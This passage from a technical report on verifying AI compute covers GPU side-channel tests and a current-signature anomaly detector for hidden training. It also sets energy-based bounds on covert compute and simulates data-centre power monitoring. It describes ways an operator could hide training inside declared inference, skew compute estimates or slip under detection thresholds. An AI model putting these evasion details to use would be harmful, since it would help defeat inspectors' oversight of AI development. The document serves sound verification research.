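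Three of the tests keep part of the chip continuously busy. In the first, the GPU searches for an input whose hash meets a set condition, which takes many tries to find but only one to check. In the second, it computes long chains of multiplications that must be done in order, so extra processing units can't speed them up. In the third, it multiplies large matrices, the work a GPU's Tensor Cores were built for. Running a language model at the same time delayed the answers to these tests on both an NVIDIA T4, an older inference chip, and an H100, and larger models tended to delay them more.

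The fourth test measures memory. The inspector fills much of the GPU's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a value that the chip can calculate only by reading that data. In a trial with an H100 and 60 gigabytes of data, the answer took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's main memory instead of the GPU's. A language model with 72 billion weights was too large to fit beside the data, so it pushed part of the data out and caused a similar delay.

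The timings show that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, but not what the chip is computing. The competing language models in these tests were running inference, and the delays would not distinguish that from training. Monfared and colleagues call their measurements indicators rather than proof, and leave detection and false-alarm rates to later work.

The tests would also interfere with honest use. The three continuous tests raised power draw and slowed the language model because they compete with it for the same hardware. The memory test hardly affected speed or power, but the operator has to keep 60 gigabytes free for the inspector and can't use that memory for a model. That would be a small burden on a chip declared idle but a heavy one on a chip meant to serve users.

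## Laboratory tests of checking a GPU against its declared work

Unlike the two classifiers, the signature check that Scher and Thiergart proposed does not depend on examples of disguised training. Kimpson found no earlier tests of the idea that used a sensor outside the chip, and ran one in November 2026.

### A day of current from one GPU

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in an H200's supply cable, at about 200,000 samples a second, with the same model of clamp-on coil that Gargiulo and Kulp had used. Gargiulo and Kulp's five-second recordings are too short to test a detector for an inspector, who would watch a GPU for hours while hidden training started and stopped.

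Every AI job used the same small language model, with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. Kimpson also recorded ordinary training, work unrelated to AI, and five ways of hiding training. In one, training and inference alternated on the chip, and in another they ran side by side as separate programs. The other three changed the timing of the training steps or lowered the GPU's power limit. The operator controlled all the software on the GPU but could not touch the coil.

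Kimpson made the recordings on several days and split them by date, using the early days for development, one later day for testing, and the day after that for setting the threshold.

### Counting cuts

The detector is an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual items without training on examples of them. Kimpson split the current measurements into five-second windows and described each with 25 features adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's. He trained the forest only on windows of idle, prefill and decode.

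To build one tree, the program picks a random feature and a random value between that feature's lowest and highest, then splits the windows at that value. It keeps splitting each group in the same way. Suppose 99 windows have values between 1 and 2 on some feature and one window has a value of 10. A random cut between 1 and 10 separates the odd window from the rest eight times out of nine. Separating two windows near the middle of the other 99 usually takes many more cuts.

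To score a new window, the program follows it through the same cuts and counts how many it passes before the tree ends. It repeats this in 500 trees and converts the average count h into a score:

score = 2^(−h/c)

Here c is the expected number of cuts in a random tree built from the same number of windows. A window that takes c cuts to separate scores 0.5, and one that separates almost immediately scores close to 1. Kimpson kept the software's default settings, which make c about 10.

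The inspector also has to decide how high a score is too high. Kimpson took a separate recording of declared work, half decode and half idle, and set the threshold at the score that 5% of its windows exceeded. Reusing the windows from which the forest was built would have made the threshold too low, because a forest tends to give those windows lower scores. The threshold was 0.629, or about seven cuts. The recordings used to build the forest and to set the threshold together make up the reference.

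For continuous monitoring, the program scores the latest five seconds of current once every second. It starts an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold and ends it after five in a row fall below. Neighbouring windows share four seconds of signal, so three windows above the threshold are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

### Hidden training on the test day

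The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in each group of hidden training, though the forest was not trained on any of them. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete training episodes, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, a median of 3.0 seconds after the first training step.

In a quarter of the episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began. Kimpson counted these as detected because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes, and calculated the detection delay from the other episodes. The monitor still detected every episode when the 5% setting was moved anywhere between 1% and 10%, or when the alarm rule was varied from two of three windows to five of five.

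In every episode on the test day, the hidden training alternated with inference. Kimpson tested the other ways of hiding training only on recordings from the development days, when the method could still change. The tests also left out the LoRA disguise that had been hardest for both classifiers, and nobody adjusted a disguise to evade this check.

An operator who did might need to lower a hidden run's score only slightly. The hidden run most similar to declared work had a lowest score of 0.658, against the threshold of 0.629. The threshold is uncertain because it comes from two short recordings, and it ranged from 0.545 to 0.641 when Kimpson resampled them.

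During 8.8 hours of declared work on the test day, the monitor raised one alarm, which came while the GPU was idle. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran decode for only 28 minutes, with no prefill. A detector with the telemetry study's false-alarm rate would raise no alarms in 28 minutes of decode about one time in six, so this part of the test is too short to show that the signature check raises fewer false alarms on a GPU that is serving users.

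### Gaps in the reference

The check works only if the reference contains everything the operator has declared. An inspector could accidentally leave something out, for example by recording the GPU during decode but not while idle. Kimpson tested this case by building the forest from decode alone. The outcome depended on whether the recordings that set the threshold also lacked idle periods.

| Work used to build the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training on the test day | Declared work on the test day |
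|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm, during idle |
| Decode | Decode | Alarm already on at the start of 164 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

When both lacked a recording of the idle GPU, the monitor raised an alarm almost every time the GPU was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the inspector would notice at once and could add the missing recording.

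The mistake in the last row is more dangerous because nothing appears to be wrong. The forest was fitted without idle windows, so they scored high. They also made up half of the recordings used to set the threshold, which only 5% of those recordings may exceed. The threshold therefore rose from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. Prefill was also missing from the data used to fit the forest, but the higher threshold hid that omission because prefill no longer exceeded it.

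An inspector can expose this fault by running known training on the GPU and checking that the monitor raises an alarm. The working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. However, ordinary training is so different from the declared work that a monitor with a slightly raised threshold would still pass this test while missing training mixed with inference. Kimpson therefore recommends test runs that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden work might.

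Inspectors also have to witness the recording of the reference, because the operator controls what the GPU runs while they make it.

### Changes from day to day

In Kimpson's recordings, the decode signature hardly changed over five days. The check flagged 5 of 850 decode windows from four different days. Each flagged window was the first in its run, so the start of a run probably looks different from steady decoding.

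The idle results were less stable. The check flagged 9% of the idle windows from the day that set the threshold but only 0.1% of those from the day before. Part of this difference may come from the recording equipment. Kimpson did not filter out changes too fast for the sampling rate, which then appear in the recording as slower changes that never happened. The effect was negligible during training, but an idle GPU draws so little current that the false signal could be up to 13 times as strong as the real one. This matters for the whole check because idle windows largely determine the threshold.

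A reference from a single day did not work well on other days. Kimpson built references from about four minutes of decode each, and on average they flagged 29% of decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. These references were much smaller than the main one and used a different flagging rule, so the percentages can't be compared with the main results. The difference between days still suggests that inspectors should record on several days.

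Five days is also short compared with how long a treaty lasts. Karimi and colleagues' classifier lost accuracy within three months on Summit, where users often run new programs. A signature check would flag every new program until the inspectors added it to the reference.

It is unknown how many recordings inspectors would have to add. One forest could accept decode, prefill and idle together, so they would not need a separate detector for each. But Kimpson's operator served one model on one GPU, and a company serving dozens of models, with varying numbers of users and GPUs, would have far more to record. Every addition also widens the range of signals the check accepts, which might make undeclared work easier to hide.

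### Classifiers from elsewhere

Kimpson compared the signature check with several versions of the classifier from Gargiulo and Kulp. One learned from recordings of the monitored GPU, including its declared work. Two others learned from the recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, one with their disguised training included and one without. The last learned from new recordings that Kimpson made on the monitored GPU, following Gargiulo and Kulp's design. In the hidden run shown in the table, training and inference ran side by side and neither paused for the other.

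| Detector | Hidden run flagged | Declared decode flagged | Declared prefill flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Classifier from the monitored GPU's own recordings | 100% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Classifier from published recordings, without disguises | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Classifier from published recordings, with disguises | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier from new recordings in the same design | 0.6% | 0% | 100% |

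The signature check and the classifier built from the GPU's own recordings had both learned from the prefill windows in the last column, so their figures there are probably too favourable. Otherwise the two did about equally well, but the classifier was less steady. Almost all the windows used to set its threshold scored exactly zero, so the threshold was zero, and a single vote for "training" among its 500 trees was enough to flag a window. On the test day it raised three alarms during the 28 minutes of decode, while the signature check raised none.

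The classifiers trained on recordings from elsewhere missed the hidden run, mistook prefill for training, or did both. This may be partly because the disguised recordings contain a lot of decoy inference labeled as training. But the classifier trained on the new recordings saw no disguised examples in training and still flagged all the prefill as training, so there are probably other causes. The models in the published recordings were at least 20 times larger than Kimpson's, and Kimpson's equipment sampled and filtered the current differently. Even on the published recordings, Kimpson's version was only 91% accurate, compared with the 97% that Gargiulo and Kulp reported.

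The comparison is therefore a poor way to rank the two approaches, but it shows that an inspector cannot tell in advance whether a classifier built elsewhere will miss training or flag honest work on a particular machine. To find out, the inspector would have to record the operator's declared work, which is most of what the signature check requires.

### What an alarm means

A classifier's alarm means that the GPU appears to be training, while an alarm from the signature check means only that the GPU is doing something the operator did not declare. When Kimpson ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the check was in alarm 99.8% of the time and the classifier raised no alarm. The check also flagged every window of a run that performed all the steps of training but discarded each update, so the model never learned anything.

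A higher score doesn't make training more likely either. Hidden training, ordinary training and work unrelated to AI all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, because the forest makes every cut within the range of the declared work. A window just outside that range therefore ends up in the same leaves as one far outside it.

The alarm is useful only if the agreement requires the operator to declare all work, because undeclared work is then a breach or at least a reason to ask questions. Kimpson compares this with nuclear inspections. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency defines an anomaly as an unusual condition that might result from the diversion of nuclear material or the misuse of inspected equipment. An anomaly does not establish a violation, so inspectors first look for an innocent explanation, such as an error in the records, and treat the matter as serious if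 nobody can provide one. The glossary's examples include unreported changes in how a plant operates, tampering with the agency's equipment, and refusing inspectors access they have a right to.

Each of these has a counterpart in a data centre. An operator might change its serving software without telling the inspectors, interfere with a coil, or refuse to show the code that was running when an alarm went off. Nuclear inspectors can settle the question by measuring the material again, but a computation leaves nothing to measure once it has finished. Data-centre inspectors would depend on records of the code and its inputs, which the operator would have to be unable to alter afterwards.

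### How often alarms would come

Every false alarm could send inspectors back to the operator's code. One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds rare, but a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would produce

10,000 / 8.8 ≈ 1,100 alarms an hour

if every GPU had the same rate. No inspectorate could examine that many.

This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single alarm. If alarms occur independently, one alarm in 8.8 hours is consistent with about 30 to 6,300 alarms an hour across the cluster. The rate during decode, which matters more on a cluster that serves users, is even less certain. Kimpson calculates that 28 minutes without an alarm rule out only rates above 6.3 an hour per GPU, or 63,000 an hour for 10,000 GPUs.

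Longer recordings could show whether the false-alarm rate is low enough. After T GPU-hours without an alarm, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/T per GPU-hour. If the inspectors can handle one alarm a day from the whole cluster, which runs 240,000 GPU-hours a day, they would need three times that, or 720,000 GPU-hours, without an alarm. That is three days of witnessed, declared work on all 10,000 GPUs, and longer if a few alarms occur.

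A large training run needs many GPUs for weeks, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when hundreds of GPUs trigger alarms at once, or when one GPU spends an unusually large share of the week in alarm. Kimpson did not test this. Legitimate activity could also trigger many alarms at once, since an operator usually updates the software on all its servers within a short period.

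### Warhead templates

Arms-control researchers have worked for decades on a similar problem. Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly counted missiles and bombers. Yan and Glaser (2015) point out in *Nuclear Warhead Verification* that future treaties may limit warheads themselves, and that inspectors would then have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design.

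The conference paper *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* describes two ways to verify warheads. In the attribute approach, inspectors check whether a warhead has general properties, such as containing more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. In the template approach, they record the radiation from one warhead known to be genuine and compare the radiation from other warheads with that record. A classifier resembles the attribute approach because it looks for general properties of training, and a signature check resembles the template approach.

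Yan and Glaser report that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes, and best suited to checking many items of the same type. That would suit AI chips if, as Scher and Thiergart expect, most of them run inference for a small number of popular models. Templates don't have to be detailed. Kimpson's check uses 25 numbers, and Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) note in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that a system from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States identifies warhead components from 16. An earlier version of that system had been in use since 1994 at Pantex, an American weapons plant, to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in closed containers.

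According to Yan and Glaser, the most fundamental difficulty with templates is making sure that the reference warhead is genuine. Kimpson sees the same difficulty in the signature check. One proposal for warheads is to pick the reference at random from those deployed on missiles, presumably because a state would not arm its missiles with fakes. Data centre inspectors could likewise choose a random moment to record servers handling real users' requests.

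Random choice would give less assurance for GPUs than for warheads, however. A missile carries either a real warhead or a fake one, but a GPU can answer real users and do something else at the same time, so the inspectors would still have to see all the code that is running. A warhead design also stays the same for many years, while an AI company may change its models and software every few weeks, and the inspectors would have to repeat the recording after each major change. Templates are also sensitive, since a recording of a warhead's radiation reveals part of its design. Warhead inspectors therefore rely on information barriers, devices that take the measurement and show only whether it matches.

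## Theory and measurement of how much computation a power reading can bound

Some laws define the AI models they cover by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53, and both laws rely on developers' own figures. To check such a figure, an inspector would need to know how much computation ran in total, regardless of kind. Power seems natural to measure because every operation uses energy.

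The same measurement might show whether a cluster did more work than its operator declared. Baker and colleagues call this check compute accounting. The inspector adds up the declared work, compares it with the total that the chips performed, and asks whether the difference could hide a large training run. Counting the hours in which chips were busy gives a poor estimate of the total, because a busy chip may do anything from under 1% to about 90% of the arithmetic it is capable of. Baker and colleagues therefore consider estimating the total from power:

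operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

P(t) is the power at time t, and e(t) is the number of operations the chip performs per joule at that moment. A meter measures P but not e, which can vary widely.

### Energy per operation

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues start from the law P = αCV²f + P_stat. If a chip completes N operations in each clock cycle, it performs N × f operations a second. Dividing the switching power αCV²f by that rate gives r, the energy of one operation:

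r = αCV² / N

The clock frequency f cancels out, so a faster clock affects the energy per operation only by requiring a higher voltage V. The number format, the data and the software determine the other quantities.

To find out how much r varies, Kimpson and colleagues multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices on an NVIDIA A100, using 60 combinations of number format, data location and data values. They divided the energy of each multiplication by its roughly 17 billion operations to get the energy per operation.

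| What varies | Highest energy per operation divided by lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit whole numbers | 13.5 |
| Values of the numbers | 1.88 |
| Whether the data fit in the chip's cache or came from its memory | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | about 1.5 (assumed, not measured) |

Across all 60 combinations, an operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). If a meter shows that a GPU used 200 joules on matrix multiplications, the GPU could have performed anywhere from about 10 trillion to about 254 trillion operations. If the inspector knows that the work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 91 trillion and 182 trillion, because each operation then uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules.

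Other measurements also show that power depends on the values being multiplied. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied matrices of the same size on an A100 and found that power varied by up to 67% depending on their values. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) adds that multiplications with random matrices in that test also ran about 4% slower than those with fixed values, which raises the difference in energy per operation to about 74%. It also describes tests by Gregersen and colleagues in which the values changed power by almost 40%.

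The effect of data location was small only because the test did a great many operations for each byte it fetched. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an A100 uses 0.70 picojoules for a 16-bit operation in its matrix units and about 105 picojoules to fetch a byte from memory, so fetching one byte takes as much energy as about 150 operations. The figures in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) give a ratio of about 180 for an H100.

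An inspector could get the same energy reading from different amounts of computation, depending on the mix of prefill and decode. In the earlier example of a 2,000-token prompt and 32 users, fetching the weights adds only 0.05 picojoules to each prefill operation but 3.3 picojoules to each decode operation. By this rough estimate, a decode operation uses about five times as much energy as a prefill operation. Wang and colleagues found that the number of users had an even larger effect. Serving 256 requests at once instead of one cut the energy per output token by a factor of 17 to 72, although the arithmetic per token is about the same.

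Energy per operation also changes when an operator improves the software. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, found that moving data took 17.9% of the energy of a large matrix multiplication on a B200 with standard software. Their software reduced that share to 12.6% and the total energy by about 5.5%. When they assumed one fixed energy per operation for a range of such jobs, their predictions of total energy were off by 5.9% on average and 25% at worst.

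Voltage is the least certain entry in the table. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the A100's clock, so they assumed the voltage varies by about 10% either way, which gives a factor of (1.1/0.9)² ≈ 1.5. Liu and colleagues measured a voltage curve that is nearly flat at low clock speeds and steep near the top, so the true range depends on which clock speeds the operator uses.

### An energy budget and a capacity limit

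Kimpson and colleagues then asked how much hidden compute a given energy reading leaves possible. Suppose the inspector has a trustworthy meter and has confirmed by other means that the declared work really ran. Over a period of T seconds, the energy E that the meter records has three parts:

E = r_d × D + r_c × H + E₀

D is the number of declared operations, and r_d is the average energy each one uses. H is the number of hidden operations, and r_c is the average energy each one uses. E₀ is the overhead, the energy the machine uses for everything except arithmetic, such as leakage and cooling. The inspector knows E and D but has only a range for each of the other quantities.

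An honest run could use as much as r_hi × D + E₀,hi, where r_hi is the highest plausible energy per declared operation and E₀,hi the highest plausible overhead. A reading at or below this amount gives the inspector no grounds for an alarm. Replacing E with its three parts and solving for H gives

H ≤ [(r_hi − r_d) × D + (E₀,hi − E₀)] / r_c

The inspector does not know r_d, E₀ or r_c and has to allow for the least favourable values. These are the lowest plausible energy per declared operation, r_lo, the lowest plausible overhead, and the lowest plausible energy per hidden operation, r_min. If ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead, then

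H ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) × D + ΔE₀] / r_min

It helps to state this as a share of what the machine could do. Let F be the GPU's peak rate in the declared number format, so that F × T is its capacity over the period, and let h be the share of that capacity that the declared work uses. Dividing both sides by F × T gives the energy limit:

H / (F × T) ≤ s × h + b

where s = (r_hi − r_lo) / r_min and b = ΔP₀ / (r_min × F). ΔP₀ is the uncertainty about the overhead in watts, or ΔE₀ / T. The term s × h grows with the amount of declared work, because every declared operation has an uncertain cost. The term b comes from the overhead and stays even when the declared work is small.

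Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for hidden work. Hidden work may use a faster number format, so let γ be the peak rate of the hidden format divided by that of the declared one. The capacity limit is then (1 − h) × γ.

Both limits apply at once, so the largest amount of hidden compute that the reading cannot rule out is the smaller of the two:

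β(h) = min[s × h + b, (1 − h) × γ]

β is measured in units of the machine's capacity. When h is small, the energy limit is the tighter one, because there is little declared work to be uncertain about. When h is close to 1, the chip has almost no time left and the capacity limit is tighter. The worst case for the inspector is where the two lines cross. Setting them equal gives

h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ) and β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

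### A worst case of 1.16

Kimpson and colleagues measured the remaining quantities on the A100. To find the energy of a hidden operation, they ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second period, added different amounts of extra work and recorded how much the total energy rose. This leaves out the power that the chip would have drawn anyway. For the overhead, they recorded the chip's power in several idle states, from a cold start to the moment after heavy work. It ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts, and they widened the range by 5% at each end to allow for sensor error.

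| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r_hi, r_lo | Highest and lowest energy per declared 16-bit operation | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
| r_min | Lowest energy per hidden operation, in 8-bit whole numbers | 0.51 picojoules |
| ΔP₀ | Uncertainty about overhead power | 41.2 watts |
| F | Peak rate for 16-bit operations | 312 trillion a second |
| γ | Peak 8-bit rate divided by peak 16-bit rate | 2 |

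These values give

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the GPU's capacity. The energy limit (2.14 × 0.42 + 0.26) and the capacity limit (0.58 × 2) are then both about 1.16.

A value above 1 means that the reading cannot rule out a hidden workload with more operations than the GPU could perform in the whole period in the declared format. This is possible because β counts operations, and an A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In the remaining 58% of the period, it could perform as many 8-bit operations as it could 16-bit operations in 1.16 periods. This figure is based on the published peak rates. At the rates that Kimpson and colleagues reached in practice, γ is 1.25 and β* falls to 0.91.

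β* is an upper limit, and the real uncertainty could be smaller, because the calculation assumes that declared work, hidden work and overhead can all take their cheapest values at the same time. In a direct test on another A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that undeclared work worth 0.41 of the GPU's capacity could still fit within the energy an honest run might use.

Number format strongly affects the result. Training an advanced model in 8-bit integers is impractical, so an inspector worried about training could assume that hidden work uses 16-bit numbers. The minimum energy per operation for hidden work is then 0.76 picojoules, γ is 1, and β* falls to 0.66.

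This calculation assumes the declared work is matrix multiplication with few memory fetches, which describes training and prefill better than decode. An inspector who knew only that a GPU was serving a language model, and not how many users it served at once, would have to allow a wider range of energy per declared operation, so s would be larger. β* cannot exceed γ, however large s is, because the hidden work must fit on the chip.

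### What would narrow the uncertainty

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how far β* would fall if the inspector knew or could assume more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | What changes | β* | Can an inspector meet it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meter is trusted, and the inspector has confirmed the declared work and its number format | Starting values | 1.16 | Only with methods still in development |
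| The inspector observes the clock speed and where the data are stored | Removes the uncertainty about voltage and memory use | Not calculated | No |
| The inspector runs the declared work again on their own hardware | r_hi − r_lo falls from 1.09 to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 | Useful only if the clock speed is known |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two measured examples of useful work | r_min rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 | It is an assumption about the operator |
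| The GPU is in use for the whole period | ΔP₀ falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 | It is an assumption about the operator |

The main obstacle is learning the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues name three ways to do it. The chip could report its speed in a form the operator cannot forge, the agreement could require a fixed speed, or an antenna near the rack could pick up the radio waves that a circuit emits at its clock frequency. None of these is ready for use. They gave no value for β* at this step because they had not measured the effect of voltage.

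The inspector could rerun the declared work to measure the energy it uses, which would narrow the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules to the difference between the inspector's hardware and the operator's. The measurements on four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, and Kimpson and colleagues allowed for a gap of 0.05 picojoules, which gives a β* of 0.34. A gap of 0.2 picojoules, which they consider for chips from different makers, would give about 0.54. If the clock speed is unknown, the operator's chips may run at a different voltage from the inspector's. Rerunning the work then hardly helps, and β* stays at about 1.

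The largest reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, depends on what the hidden work is. The operations that used the least energy in the tests multiplied matrices full of zeros, which compute nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted it to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. An operation used 2.54 picojoules in one version they tested and 3.21 in the other, at least about five times the lowest figure from the earlier tests. Dividing the spare energy by the larger number gives a much lower limit on hidden operations. But nobody has shown that all useful work uses this much energy, and the test did not include training. An inspector could rely on the 0.071 only after measuring many more kinds of work.

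The final step excludes the overhead of a cold, unused chip from the range, because a chip that works throughout the period cannot be cold or unused. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the overhead. If the inspector could measure the overhead directly, only the sensor's error would remain and β* would fall to about 0.03.

Suppose the bound for a single GPU holds for each of 10,000 A100s. With a β* of 1.16, the power readings could not rule out 10^25 hidden operations after 32 days. With a β* of 0.059, it would take about 21 months to reach that point. In the first case, an inspector with only the meter and a checked declaration could miss a run as large as the EU's threshold, although these would be 8-bit operations at full speed, which are a poor way to train a model.

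Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the bound to many GPUs. An operator can divide declared work among chips and formats in many ways, and how this affects the total uncertainty is an open question. Their numbers also come from one GPU model and from the chip's own energy counter. A meter outside the chip would also measure power-supply losses and cooling power, which would widen the range of overheads and raise β*.

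The bound uses only total energy. Patterns in power over time, which Kimpson and colleagues use in a separate study to look for training, could also tighten the estimate of how much computation ran, because a real chip cannot change its power arbitrarily fast.

### Estimates on cooperative machines

When nobody is trying to mislead the inspector, energy and computation are closely related. Karfakis and colleagues calculated the energy of language-model jobs on A100s from the known work alone and were within 3–7% on average. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) covers almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU. On each type, power rose roughly in a straight line with the rate of useful arithmetic. A single line for each type predicted power with an error of about 10%, and fitting a separate line for each number format and batch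 size reduced the error to about 1%. An inspector who knew the format and batch size could use such a line to estimate the rate of arithmetic from power, at least for training that keeps the arithmetic units busy, but the line fails for small batches.

A researcher tested estimates in that direction in two small experiments. The aim was to recover the number of training operations from readings of the hardware, without seeing the code. The estimator works much like the energy budget:

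operations = (E_net − e_m × B − P_o × t) / e

E_net is the energy used above the idle level, B is the amount of data moved to and from memory, and e_m is the energy per unit of data. P_o is a fixed overhead power, t is the length of the run, and e is the energy per operation. The researcher fitted e, e_m and P_o to training runs with known operation counts, then applied the formula to other runs.

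The first experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, the small board from which Horvath and colleagues recovered weights. The researcher ran a script that trained small transformers on random tokens, and kept the 21 configurations in which the GPU was busy at least 80% of the time. In each of 200 rounds, the researcher fitted the formula to 14 of them and tested it on the other 7. The average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the rounds at least one run was off by more than 10%.

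The second experiment used two V100s, data-centre GPUs from an older generation, which each trained a copy of the same model and exchanged gradients. The formula had an added term for the traffic between them. The experiment covered 88 configurations, each run ten times, and the median error was 15.1%. Using power alone, without the memory and GPU-to-GPU traffic readings, reduced the error to 12.9%. A small neural network in place of the formula had a median error of 10.4%.

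These errors are much smaller than the uncertainty in Kimpson and colleagues' bound, mainly because the test conditions fixed most of the factors that the bound allows to vary. On each machine, all the runs used the same number format and software and kept the GPU busy with the same kind of work. The researcher also fitted the formula on the same machine used to test it. The energy per operation therefore varied little. The median error also describes a typical run, whereas β* describes the worst run that the reading allows.

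The researcher also altered some of the V100 training runs to make the estimates too low, using at most twice the GPU time of an ordinary run. The strongest changes raised the median error to about 25%. In the worst case the estimate was 41% too low, so the true count was about 1.7 times the estimate. The neural network, which had been the most accurate on ordinary runs, was also the easiest to mislead. The same person designed the estimator and the altered runs, so a separate team with more time might cause larger errors. All the readings came from telemetry, which an operator could forge.

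The operations counted under a law may also differ from those reflected in a power reading. The two experiments counted the operations that the training method requires, but energy depends on the operations the chip carries out. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations in which the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who compared the energy with the declaration could suspect an honest operator of hiding 5 × 10^24 operations. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could limit how much repetition is allowed, but forbidding it altogether would make training much less efficient.

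They expect the two counts to match in inference, which has no such repetition. But matrix units work on blocks of fixed width, and the hardware fills the unused part of a block with zeros. In decode with small batches, Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 performed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needed. A declaration would therefore have to state how many operations the chips will execute at the batch sizes the operator actually uses.

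## Simulations of a power meter on a whole data centre

Total energy use puts only a weak limit on the amount of hidden computation, but the timing of power draw can still show what kind of work is running. Kimpson and colleagues tested this with simulated power readings in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, their second paper of October 2026. They asked whether an inspector with a single meter on a whole data centre could tell that it was mainly training models when the operator had declared inference.

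### The beat of a training run

The GPUs in a large training run compute and exchange gradients in step, so their power swings add up. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes GPUs that draw close to their rated power while they compute and can fall close to idle power while they communicate. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that a run on 100,000 H100s would make the power drawn from the grid swing by about 67 megawatts.

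A data centre's total power varies much less when its servers fluctuate independently, as they do in inference. If the power of one server varies by 1 kilowatt, 10,000 synchronised servers together vary by 10 megawatts, but 10,000 independent ones vary by about 100 kilowatts, because the combined variation of independent servers grows with the square root of their number. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes the variation in inference as random and driven by users, and the swings in training as driven by a scheduler. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not create the repeated swings seen in training.

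Grid engineers have detected regular power swings from outside a working data centre. A paper co-written by Vanfretti (2026) reports them at a data-centre substation on the grid of Dominion Energy, an American utility. The swings appeared after a nearby power line failed and at first looked like a grid fault, but longer records showed that the data centre's own load was cycling. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) gives the rate as about 0.40 hertz, or one swing every 2.5 seconds.

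### A simulated data centre

Kimpson and colleagues generated their five-minute power traces from the grid-stability model in Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In the model, each training step has a high-power phase that takes up 55–80% of the step, then a phase in which power is about 30% lower. Each run has its own cadence between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, and step length varies randomly by about 10%.

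These random variations average out over many steps, but real runs also speed up or slow down for longer periods, for example when a GPU overheats or a network link is congested. Kimpson and colleagues therefore added a slow drift in the cadence. They expressed its size as the typical difference, in hertz, between the cadence at a given moment and its long-run value.

In both versions of the simulated data centre, one main job uses 90% of the AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the other 10%. The main job is training in one version and inference in the other. The simulation therefore tests whether a detector can recognise training as the main job when some training is always running in the background.

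Ko and Zhu did not model inference, because they expected it to run intermittently in separate, low-power facilities, so Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own inference load. It combines a steady level at half of peak power, random noise between 0.1 and 4 hertz to represent decode, and short bursts to represent prefill. They deliberately made it noisy. In the frequency range the detector searches, simulated inference fluctuates more than simulated training, but its fluctuations are spread over many frequencies, while those of training are concentrated around one.

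### Following a drifting cadence

The simplest detector calculates how much the power varies at each frequency over the whole trace and looks for a peak. This works if the cadence is steady, but if it drifts, the peak spreads over many frequencies and becomes hard to distinguish from the background.

Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research, where the signal may also drift in frequency. They cut each trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measured the strength of the signal in each frame at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. The result is a spectrogram, a map of signal strength by time and frequency. They then compared each strength with the median for its frame:

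L = ln(strength at this frequency / median strength in this frame)

A value of 0 is typical, and a value of 3 means the signal is about 20 times as strong as usual.

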